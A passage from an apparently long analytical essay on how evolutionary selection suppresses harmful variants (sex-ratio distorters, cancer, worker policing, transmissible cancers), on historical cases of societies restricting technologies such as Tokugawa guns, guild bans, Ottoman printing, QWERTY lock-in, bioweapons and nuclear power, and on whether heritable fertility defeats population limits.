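Because suppressors take time to appear, traits are still distorted some of the time. Scott and West estimate the long-run average distortion as

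*k* · [*θ*/(1 − *θ*)] · (*ρ*_D/*ρ*_S),

where *k* is the distorter's full strength, *θ* is the share of the genome that benefits from the distortion, and *ρ*_D and *ρ*_S are the rates at which a gene gives rise to new distorters and suppressors. In human females, about 4 per cent of genes would benefit from a bias towards daughters. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is about 4 per cent of full strength, but if distorters arise ten times as easily as suppressors, it is about 42 per cent. The size of the genome makes no difference, since a larger one produces more of both.

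Fruit flies provide some of the best evidence. In *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so over 80 per cent of a male's offspring can be daughters. Presgraves and colleagues explain that this bias is rarely visible because another gene, *Nmy*, silences *Dox*. *Nmy* originated as a copy of *Dox* and works by producing small RNA molecules. Scott and West cite experiments in which similar suppressors evolved in the laboratory, and report that suppressors of other sex-ratio distorters have spread through a whole population in as few as five generations. But suppression often leaves the distorter in the genome. When flies of different species interbreed, their offspring may inherit a distorter without its suppressor, and the skewed sex ratio returns.

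Scott and West's model leaves out drivers that gain only by disabling rival sperm, as the t-haplotype does. Suppressors can evolve against these too. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly and found such suppressors to be widespread. Some drivers still succeed. According to Presgraves and colleagues, *Spok2*, which kills fungal spores that lack it, probably spread to every member of one species before some strains lost it. Biologists can easily miss such cases, because a driver that every individual carries is no longer displacing any alternative, so the known cases may make suppression look more reliable than it is.

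### Cancer and body size

All the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, so most of them can pass on their genes only by helping the body to reproduce. But mutations sometimes produce a cell that divides without restraint, and its descendants multiply faster than their neighbours. Several safeguards usually have to fail before this becomes a cancer. One is TP53, a gene whose protein can make a cell with damaged DNA destroy itself. People born with one defective copy have about a 90 per cent lifetime risk of cancer, according to *Peto's Paradox*.

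Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, uses a standard formula for the risk *p* of a particular cancer when that risk is small:

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)^*M*

Here *C* is the number of stem cells, which divide to renew a tissue, *u* is the mutation rate per division, *k* is the number of divisions per year, *T* is the length of life in years, and *M* is the number of mutations that the cancer requires. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) note in *Paradoxical indeed* that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. By the formula, a human's risk of a cancer that requires four mutations should therefore be 1,000 × 30⁴, or 810 million, times a mouse's. The actual difference is nowhere near that large, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

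The usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals evolved better safeguards. Elephants descend from an animal probably about the size of a rock hyrax (3 kilograms). Nunney calculates that to keep their risk of bowel cancer as low as a hyrax's, elephants would need either roughly two more tumour-suppressor genes or a 36-fold lower mutation rate. Extra safeguards are so effective because a cell must lose all of them before it becomes cancerous.

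Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) challenged the paradox in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, using autopsy data from 263 species that showed more cancer in larger animals. Compton and colleagues replied that the puzzle concerns the size of the increase, and Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. Their objection seems correct, since the increase is far smaller than the formula predicts. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger.

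Up to 25 per cent of humans die of cancer, but *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* estimates from 644 captive animals that about 5 per cent of elephants do. African elephants have 19 extra copies of TP53, which *TP53 copy number expansion* suggests may have helped them evolve large bodies. Nunney doubts that natural selection favoured most of these copies. Fourteen of the 19 now encode at most 88 of the original protein's 390 amino acids, and their number is consistent with accumulation by chance. One or a few may be useful, and *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that one copy can trigger cell death. Elephants probably have better defences against cancer than their small ancestors did, but the number of TP53 copies is a poor measure of the improvement.

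### Policing among workers

In most species of bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes how other workers often prevent this by destroying the eggs or attacking the workers that lay them, a behaviour called worker policing.

One explanation for policing is relatedness. A worker's relatedness is one half to her own son and one quarter to her brother, a son of the queen. If the queen mated once, a worker's relatedness to a nephew, another worker's son, is three-eighths, so she has no genetic reason to prefer brothers to nephews. If the queen mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters and this figure falls towards one-eighth. A worker then passes on more of her genes if the colony raises brothers instead of nephews. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social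 Insects* contrasts this account with one based on efficiency, in which natural selection favours policing because egg-laying workers reduce the colony's output. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes evidence that efficiency matters as well as relatedness.

Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee, in *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies* (2006). Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. Workers also laid fewer eggs in species where they were less closely related to one another, the opposite of what we would expect if they held back voluntarily to help their kin. The sample is small, but the results suggest that workers hold back largely because their eggs would not survive. In a broader comparison published the same year, they found that relatedness helps explain which species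 police. Unlike the moralists in Boyd and Richerson's model, workers benefit from policing through their relatives, so policing can persist even if nobody punishes those who fail to do it.

### Lineages that outlive their group

A cancer usually dies with its host, however fast it has grown. Worker insects that ruin their colony face the same limit, unless their offspring can move to another one. One line of the Cape honeybee in South Africa has done this. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* describes workers' contribution to reproduction as small in European honeybees, larger in African ones and extreme in the Cape bee, whose workers can produce daughters without mating.

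Cape workers enter the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs there, even while the queen is alive. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* describes how the egg-layers do not forage and the colony eventually loses its queen and dies, but their offspring can move on to other nests. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports the loss of thousands of colonies a year since 1990, over an area of about 275,000 square kilometres. All the parasites there descend from a single worker.

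A few cancers have also escaped their hosts. To do so, their cells must reach another animal and survive its immune system. A tumour that dogs still transmit during mating arose 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. Tasmanian devils spread two facial cancers by biting one another. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* dates these to about 1986 and 2011. Some local devil populations have fallen by as much as 80 per cent, according to *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits*. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria* reports that a cancer in soft-shell clams is more than 200 years old. Such escapes are very rare, since among vertebrates biologists know of them only in dogs and devils.

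Isolation can still contain a lineage after it has escaped. *Transmission of canine transmissible venereal tumour between two dogs* explains that the dog tumour was once widespread in the United Kingdom but declined when free-roaming dogs disappeared. The tumour usually regresses within nine months and seldom kills its host, so it can persist without destroying the population it depends on. The Cape bees, by contrast, kill their host colonies and so need a steady supply of new ones.

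### Suppression without rivals

Animals and colonies with good defences against harmful variants leave more descendants, which inherit those defences. Natural selection among animals therefore removes many of the mutations that would weaken their defences against harmful genes and cells. Selection among colonies, which biologists call between-group selection, likewise removes many of the mutations that would weaken a colony's defences.

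Suppose that suppressing harmful variants reduces a group's output by 1 per cent, and that in each generation these variants appear in 5 per cent of groups without suppression and halve their output. Groups without suppression then lose 2.5 per cent on average, so groups with it gain on them by about 1.5 per cent a generation and grow from 1 per cent of all groups to half in about 300 generations. If the variants later appear in only 1 per cent of groups without suppression, the average loss falls to 0.5 per cent and those groups grow faster. Suppression can therefore decline after a long period of success, until harmful variants become common enough to favour it again.

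A society without rivals, such as a single world state, would lack this correction, because no better-protected society could replace it if its defences failed. The closest biological parallel is an animal past the age of reproduction. It still has the defences it inherited, but it would leave few extra descendants if those defences lasted longer. The theory of cancer suppression predicts that after this age, cancers of fast-dividing tissues will become increasingly common relative to other cancers. Nunney reports that worldwide data on ten human cancers show this pattern.

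The cancer formula also shows how quickly a fixed set of defences can wear out. If a cancer that requires four mutations has a 0.1 per cent chance of arising in one lifespan, doubling the lifespan raises the chance to about 1.6 per cent. At ten times the lifespan, cancer is practically certain. A society with a single set of four safeguards would fare better, because it has only one set to lose, whereas any of a body's vast number of cells can start a cancer. But the society's risk would still grow quickly if its safeguards failed independently and at random and were never repaired. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing all four within a century would become about 1.1 per cent over two centuries and 54 per cent over ten.

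People, however, can repair safeguards. They can notice that a court has become corrupt and reform it before the damage spreads, whereas natural selection acts only after some animals have left fewer descendants. But people disagree about what to protect. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, compares nation states to bodies but points out that internal conflicts shape a state's policies, while a body's cells follow instructions in their shared DNA. A world state could also preserve some competition among its provinces, so that well-run ones grew at the expense of others, but this would do little against a strategy that could move between provinces as Cape bees move between colonies.

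Unlike many of the strategies a society might want to block, cancer and egg-laying workers also reduce the output of the body or colony, so competition among groups favours suppressing them. Farming increased the number of people a territory could feed, and the joyless labour in Bostrom's scenario would increase output, so competition would favour societies that allowed such strategies over those that banned them. A society without rivals could keep the ban without losing ground, but if its enforcers became corrupt, no better-run society would take its place.

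## How long have societies held back productive or powerful technologies?

Assadi explains that farming spread because farmers had larger populations and so tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming, and after several thousand years nearly everyone lived by farming. Foragers who disliked the change could not have prevented it, because a ban would have had to cover every community that might one day become their neighbour.

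### The health of early farmers

Archaeologists compared skeletons from before and after people at Dickson Mounds in Illinois turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150, and Jared Diamond summarised the results in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). Enamel defects, the grooves that poor diet or illness in childhood leaves in teeth, rose by nearly half. Signs of anaemia, such as porous skull bone, became four times as common, and signs of long infection, such as roughened shin bones, became three times as common. Life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

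These figures may overstate the decline. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues pointed out that bones take time to show a disease, so someone who died quickly may leave an unmarked skeleton, while a marked one may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years. Farmers probably had more children than foragers, and when people have more children, the average age at death in a cemetery falls even if nobody's chances of survival change, because more of the population is young.

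Height avoids some of these problems. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than the foragers who preceded them. The adjustment matters because most early European farmers descended from Anatolian migrants, who might have been shorter for genetic reasons.

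Farmers had settled in northern Germany by about 5300 BC, but the people of the Danish coast went on fishing and hunting for roughly 1,300 more years, until about 4000 BC. They acquired farmers' stone axes, so they probably knew about farming. Their coast was rich in fish and shellfish, so they may simply have had little to gain from farming. Ancient DNA suggests that immigrant farmers then replaced most of them within a few generations.

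### How fast does selection among societies work?

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) estimates from ethnographers' records that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups in New Guinea disappeared per generation, depending on the region. A defeated group usually scattered and its survivors joined their neighbours, so its customs could vanish even if most of its members lived. At these rates, a custom that helped groups survive would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a region.

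A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that 10 per cent of groups have a custom that protects them completely, that 20 per cent of the others disappear each generation, and that surviving groups of both kinds split to replace them. The custom then reaches 90 per cent of groups in about 20 generations, or 490 years. If only 10 per cent of unprotected groups disappear each generation, it takes about 1,040 years. If the custom only cuts a group's risk of disappearing from 10 to 5 per cent per generation, it takes about 2,000 years.

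Societies can also copy a successful neighbour without first losing a war to it. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people often evaluate and reshape their norms out of self-interest instead of adopting them unquestioningly. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection explains much cultural change. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports his view that people learn from many sources at once, so a custom often has no clear line of descent.

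How long a block can last depends partly on whether the society has to be replaced or can copy its rivals. A rule that slightly weakens a society may survive for centuries if only conquest can remove it. But a ruler who sees a neighbour's army using a better weapon can repeal a ban on it the same year. Blocks on visible, easily copied technologies should therefore be the shortest-lived, unless the society has no threatening neighbours.

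### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the most famous supposed case of a country that gave up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. According to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, the local lord bought two and ordered a sword maker to copy them. Armies then used guns widely in Japan's civil wars. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese abandoned guns for more than 200 years under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, lists a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban as a candidate case of technological restraint.

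The Japanese gun ban that Perrin described did not happen. Japanese historians have rejected his account since the 1980s, as *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) explains, and village records contradict it. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. After a large revolt in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, but his successor returned them almost immediately. Farmers needed guns to kill the boars, deer and monkeys that raided their crops.

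The shogunate restricted what people could do with guns. Enomoto describes an ordinance of 1610 that threatened to wipe out any village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villages kept guns under licence, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, and peasants who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. The shogunate's institutions held back armed private violence for more than two centuries while leaving the weapons in people's homes. Control weakened in the nineteenth century, when more people became landless and some became outlaws with illegal guns.

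Historians still dispute how far the government suppressed gunmaking. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a post by the blogger lupusyonderboy, summarises Perrin's evidence. In 1607 the shogunate required gunsmiths to move to one town and clear every order with the central government, which approved almost none except its own. For most of the eighteenth century, the government alternated between ordering 35 large matchlocks one year and 250 small ones the next. Alexander Astroth argues that this policy ended Japanese innovation in firearms, while the historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman argue that peace made guns irrelevant. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same government imposed both the peace and the controls. Some domains, including Sendai, quietly built up their own arsenals despite the controls, according to MLIT.

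In either case, the shogunate gave up little while it was secure. It had defeated its domestic rivals and kept most foreigners out, so a better musket would have helped mainly its enemies. That security ended when American warships arrived in 1853. The government and the domains soon began buying modern rifles, and the shogunate fell in 1868. Japan's current strict gun control began under the Allied occupation. Enomoto reports that the authorities had collected 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting rifles by the end of March 1946, and the general ban on civilian ownership has lasted ever since.

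### Guilds and neighbouring cities

Craft guilds had a clearer motive for blocking technology, since a cheaper method threatened their members' incomes. A guild was an association of the masters of one trade in one town, usually with a legal right to exclude everyone else from the trade. Guild officers inspected workshops and seized forbidden goods, and many guilds limited how many looms or assistants a master could have. Guilds flourished from about the twelfth century. France abolished its guilds in 1791, and most German states had abolished theirs by the end of the 1860s.

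Few bans on a particular machine lasted nearly as long. The ribbon loom let one worker weave several ribbons at once, and hand weavers across Europe fought it. Karl Marx recounts in *Capital* (1867) that an imperial edict banned it in Germany in 1685, that the emperor renewed the edict in 1719, and that Saxony openly allowed the loom only in 1765, 80 years after the first edict. But the edict did not bind Basel, which had left the empire's jurisdiction in 1648 and where a merchant had smuggled in a loom from the Netherlands in the 1660s. The ban moved the trade elsewhere, and Basel became a centre of European ribbon making.

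Historians dispute how much innovation guilds prevented overall. In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), S. R. Epstein argued that guilds helped technology advance because they made masters willing to train apprentices, and because travelling journeymen carried skills between towns. Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The European Guilds* (2019) instead presents guilds mainly as cartels that enriched their members and the rulers who protected them. Both could be right about different inventions, since guilds had reason to resist techniques that let unskilled workers do a master's job, but not those that made a master's skill more valuable.

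Donald Cardwell observed in *Turning Points in Western Technology* (1972) that no nation remains highly creative for more than a historically short period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law, and he attributes it to resistance to new technology. In his account, successful innovators invest in skills and equipment that the next invention will make worthless. They cannot defeat that invention in the market, so they turn to politics and seek bans, licences or protection. As a society accumulates such groups, they become more likely to get these measures.

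Technology could still advance in Europe as a whole because when one country stagnated, another could take over. Technical leadership passed from northern Italy to the Netherlands and then to Britain. A law based on so few countries is only a rough generalisation, and its "short period" is vague enough to fit many histories. But Mokyr's mechanism implies that a block can last much longer where one authority rules everyone who might adopt the invention.

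Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente developed the argument about competition in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020). Suppose a roll of ribbon costs 100 pence to make by hand and 70 on a loom, and bringing one from the next city adds 40. A guild can safely ban the loom, because imported loom-made ribbon costs 110. If better roads cut transport to 20 pence, imports cost only 90, and the guild's members lose their customers whether or not they permit the loom. They have much less reason to resist it. A guild could still save its ban by obtaining a tariff of more than 10 pence or by extending the ban to the other city, as the imperial edict tried to do.

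Desmet, Greif and Parente use competition between cities to explain why England industrialised nearly two centuries before China, despite China's huge market. England's cities competed more closely, so its guilds lost their incentive to resist new technology earlier than China's did. When calibrated to historical data on this competition, their model predicts the timing of industrialisation in both countries. Competition could therefore account for the gap, but other differences between England and China might also explain it.

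### Ottoman printing

Jewish refugees from Spain printed a book in Ottoman Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians and Greeks later opened presses there. But the first press for Turkish books in Arabic script, run by Ibrahim Müteferrika, did not publish anything until 1729. Religious authorities and copyists supposedly caused this delay of more than two centuries, and many accounts attribute it to decrees of 1485 and 1515 that forbade Muslims to print. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the claim about the decrees to European writers, and no text of either decree has been found.

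Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin offered a political explanation in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012). The sultans depended on Muslim religious authorities for their legitimacy, and mass printing would have weakened those authorities' control of knowledge. Books in Hebrew or Armenian posed no such threat. This account doesn't require a formal ban, since a printer who expected the sultan to refuse permission might never have asked for it.

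Weak demand is the main rival explanation. Few people could read, copyists supplied those who could, and Arabic script needs far more pieces of type than the Latin alphabet because its letters change shape when joined. Müteferrika's experience fits this account, since he printed only 17 titles and his press did little after his death in the 1740s. Regular printing resumed in the 1780s and expanded in the nineteenth century, when a reforming state needed textbooks and newspapers. However, his permit of 1727 excluded religious works, which probably had the most readers, so his modest sales are poor evidence of what a free press would have sold. The 236-year delay is well established, but it is unclear how much of it was due to blocking.

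### Delay without an enforcer

A better method can also spread slowly because people sensibly rely on tradition. Nunn, in *History as evolution*, presents a model in which the right choice earns *β* and the wrong one loses the same amount. In each generation there is a probability *Δ* that circumstances are drawn afresh, which may change the right choice. Some people pay *κ* to work out what is best now, while traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. The two groups do equally well when the share of traditionalists is

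*x*\* = (*κ* − *Δβ*)/[*κ*(1 − *Δ*)],

provided that *κ* is larger than *Δβ*. If *κ* is half of *β* and *Δ* is 10 per cent, 89 per cent of people are traditionalists. Suppose that a better technique then appears and this share stays the same. Only 11 per cent of people adopt it in the first generation, and it takes six generations, or about 150 years, to reach half the population. If *Δ* is 30 per cent, only 57 per cent are traditionalists and the technique passes the halfway point in two generations. Nunn cites evidence that peoples whose ancestors lived in more stable climates attach more importance to tradition. Rapid change should therefore weaken this kind of delay.

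The economist Brian Arthur described a more durable obstacle in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because producers gain experience and users can share parts and skills. In one example, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives its first user 4. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's rises by 3. Everyone chooses A, because each newcomer compares A's current payoff with the 4 that B would pay its first user. After 100 people have chosen A, it pays 20, but B would have paid 34 with the same number of users.

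The obstacle resembles the adoption thresholds of conventions, and it grows with delay. At the start, a sponsor could establish B by compensating its first 20 users for their losses, which would cost 63 in total. After 100 people have adopted A, the sponsor would have to compensate 54 newcomers, which would cost about 435 in total.

People with different tastes can become locked in as well. Suppose half of all adopters prefer A by 3 points, half prefer B by 3, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its payoff. If the two groups arrive in random order, one technology eventually leads by 31 users, after 961 adoptions on average, and everyone chooses it from then on. Each technology is equally likely to win, even if one would improve faster in the long run.

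Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriters jammed if neighbouring type bars struck in quick succession. Typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices kept buying QWERTY machines because typists already knew it. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout that placed the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists' extra speed on Dvorak's layout covered the cost of their retraining within ten days.

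Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). In the Navy study, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours of practice, while a comparison group of 18 who trained on QWERTY went from 29 to 37. But the report did not explain how the Navy chose the comparison group, and Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, may have directed the work. In a 1956 study for the General Services Administration, Earle Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who received further training. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias.

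Most later ergonomic estimates put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at about 2 to 6 per cent. If a typist gains 5 per cent and loses 100 hours to retraining, it takes 2,000 hours of typing to recover the lost time. That is about a year for a full-time typist and more than five years for someone who types an hour a day. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a large employer could have retrained its own staff and kept the benefit, so the fact that employers did not do this suggests that the benefit was small. QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that a greatly superior technology can lose, though it does show that a standard can outlast the machine it was designed for by many decades.

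Path dependence of this kind has limits. The economist Matt Clancy notes that early leads often arise for highly contingent reasons and then reinforce themselves. But inventors can look much further ahead than biological evolution and may reach the same useful discoveries by different routes. The owner of a much better technology can also lend out machines or charge early users less, as the sponsor of B does in the example above.

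### Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cloning

Modern governments have tried to block technologies worldwide. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing or possessing germ weapons, and nearly every country has joined. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

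The treaty therefore failed to restrain one of the world's two most powerful states for about 17 years. In 2026 it still has no inspectors, and the US government has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes. Yet no state has openly used biological weapons in war since the treaty took effect, partly because germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it gave up rather little because it had nuclear weapons for deterrence.

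Nuclear weapons offer a much larger military advantage, and attempts to block them have only partly succeeded. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have the weapons in 2026, and none has used one in war since 1945. Many of the countries that stopped, such as Sweden and South Korea, could count on some American protection or faced American pressure, which reduced the value of a bomb of their own. South Africa dismantled six weapons as the threats it faced receded. Restraint among the largest powers is weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

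Human reproductive cloning is the most complete case of restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Dozens of countries forbid it, though the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Few people have much to gain from breaking the rules. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a human clone would resemble one parent but have no obvious advantage over other babies. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether governments could hold back a reproductive technology that parents badly wanted.

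Gene editing may become harder to hold back, because parents could come to believe it makes their children healthier or more capable. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed.

### How much did anyone give up?

Maas and the research group AI Impacts have collected cases of restraint to learn whether anyone could slow the development of AI. Maas has found about 160 possible cases, many of which need further study. The Verfassungsblog essay argues that historians probably undercount such cases, because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace. People may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

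But a list of candidates can also overstate restraint, as the supposed Tokugawa ban shows. Maas suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the short range of batteries could also explain the decline. Some delays on the list involved no decision to refrain. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

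AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case only if an actor could have expected to gain substantial value and held back because of harms to others. A general who rejects germ weapons for fear of infecting his own army would not count, because the harm would fall on his own side. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists three investigated cases: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by means such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

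Nuclear power is the strongest of the three. AI Impacts estimates that the countries that restrict it lose 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. Much of the lost benefit, such as cleaner air, would have gone to the public rather than to the companies that might have built the plants. The restrictions also vary by country. Italy turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, while neighbouring France continued to get most of its electricity from it.

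Restrictions of this kind can eliminate the advantage that made them necessary. Korzekwa explains that a technology's price usually falls by a constant fraction each time its total output doubles, and that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Suppose two technologies start at the same price and each doubling cuts the price by 20 per cent. If regulators halt one while the other's total output doubles ten times, the second will cost about a tenth as much as the first. The regulators could then lift the ban and few customers would return, as in Arthur's model.

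Vaccine trials are a less clear case. AI Impacts estimates that using them against Covid-19 would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and saved 100,000 to a million lives, while Korzekwa more cautiously estimates many thousands of lives. Ethics boards could hold back such trials partly because regulators are blamed when a trial goes wrong and get little credit when one succeeds. But Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing two months earlier, and considers this uncertainty about who would have gained the main reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Other countries could also relax their rules. Russia and China approved vaccines before the West did, although *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that these were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

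Geoengineering may offer the largest benefit relative to its cost. Korzekwa estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists proposed it in 1974 but then largely avoided the subject for about three decades, even though no law prohibited studying it. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on using particles to limit warming. Within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold, but opposition from scientists and activists continued to stop outdoor experiments.

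## Will high-fertility groups outgrow every attempt to limit population?

A way of life can spread if its followers have more children than their neighbours and those children follow it too, even if it makes no one richer or better armed. In *The Next Million Years* (1952), the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued that this process would defeat every attempt to limit the human population. *Million-Year Prophecy*, Time's review of the book, describes his method as "social physics". He treated people much as physicists treat gas molecules, whose average behaviour is predictable even though a single molecule's is not.

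Darwin argued that natural selection gave people a strong sexual instinct and a strong attachment to the children they already have, but often only a weak wish to have children. A stronger wish was unnecessary as long as sex led to children. Contraception broke that link, so people who want children for their own sake will now have the most. If their descendants inherit the wish, it will become more common in each generation.

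In *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953), Darwin replied to a critic who expected voluntary family planning to stabilise the population. He thought instincts would take thousands of years to change, but religion could have an effect much sooner. He argued that a cheap contraceptive pill would favour any creed that forbade it, because believers would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' creed. A few years later he added that if half the world adopted a successful method of population control, the other half would eventually swamp it.

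Catholicism offers a partial test of this prediction. Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Church's ban on artificial contraception in 1968, but most Catholics in rich countries ignored it, and by 2023 Italy and Spain had only about 1.2 and 1.1 children per woman. Bostrom cites research in which Catholic women had about 20 per cent more children than women of other religions. Darwin may therefore have been right about the direction of the effect, but a religion's official teaching is a poor predictor of how many children its members will have.

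The ecologist Garrett Hardin used Darwin's argument in his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, the ruin of a shared resource that everyone is free to use. He argued that appeals to conscience eliminate it, since people who respond to them leave fewer descendants than those who don't. This holds whether children acquire the attitude through genes or upbringing. Suppose 90 per cent of couples respond to an appeal and have two children, while the rest have three. If all children take after their parents, descendants of the couples who ignored the appeal will be a majority within six generations.

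Hardin concluded that limiting births required coercion agreed to by a majority of the people affected. China made the largest attempt at coercion with its one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, though many rural couples could have a second child. Births rose only briefly after the policy ended. By 2023 the country had about one child per woman, far fewer than the new rules allowed, so the law was no longer keeping families small. A few decades are too short to test Darwin's forecast, but they show that birth rates can stay low for a long time without coercion.

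### Do large families run in families?

In real populations, the number of children people have depends only weakly on how many their parents had. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews the evidence. The statistician Ronald Fisher found in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, so a woman whose mother had five more than average could expect about one more than average. Among Danes born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 per cent with at least four siblings had 15.1 per cent of the group's children by the end of 1994. But they were only 25 or 26 by then, so part of the difference may come from starting families earlier.

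The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation within a population that genetic differences explain. Studies of modern societies mostly put the heritability of family size between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before birth rates began their long fall, and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Collins and Page explain that selection had long since removed most of the genes that reduced family size under the old conditions. When contraception and new ways of life arrived, genetic differences that had not mattered before began to influence family size because they affected how people responded to these changes.

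Collins and Page then replaced part of the United Nations' population model with an equation that animal breeders use:

Δ*f* = *h*² · (*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, Δ*f* is its change over one generation, *h*² is heritability, and *θ* is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. *θ* is larger than *f* because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, they average two children each, but the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children.

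Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently at a constant rate. *θ* is then always one child larger than *f*. With their heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children every 30 years, however high it already is. Europe had about 1.6 children per woman in the early 2010s, so the equation implies about 2.45 by the end of the century, and their full model gives 2.46. The full model also projects a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion without heritability.

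Fertility has so far moved the other way. The European Union's rate fell from 1.57 in 2016 to 1.38 in 2023. The United Nations put the world's rate at 2.25 in 2024, almost as low as Collins and Page expected it to be in the 2090s. The model is therefore a poor forecast for the next few decades, though selection may still be raising fertility. In the model, selection adds only about 0.1 children per decade, which a larger cultural change could easily hide.

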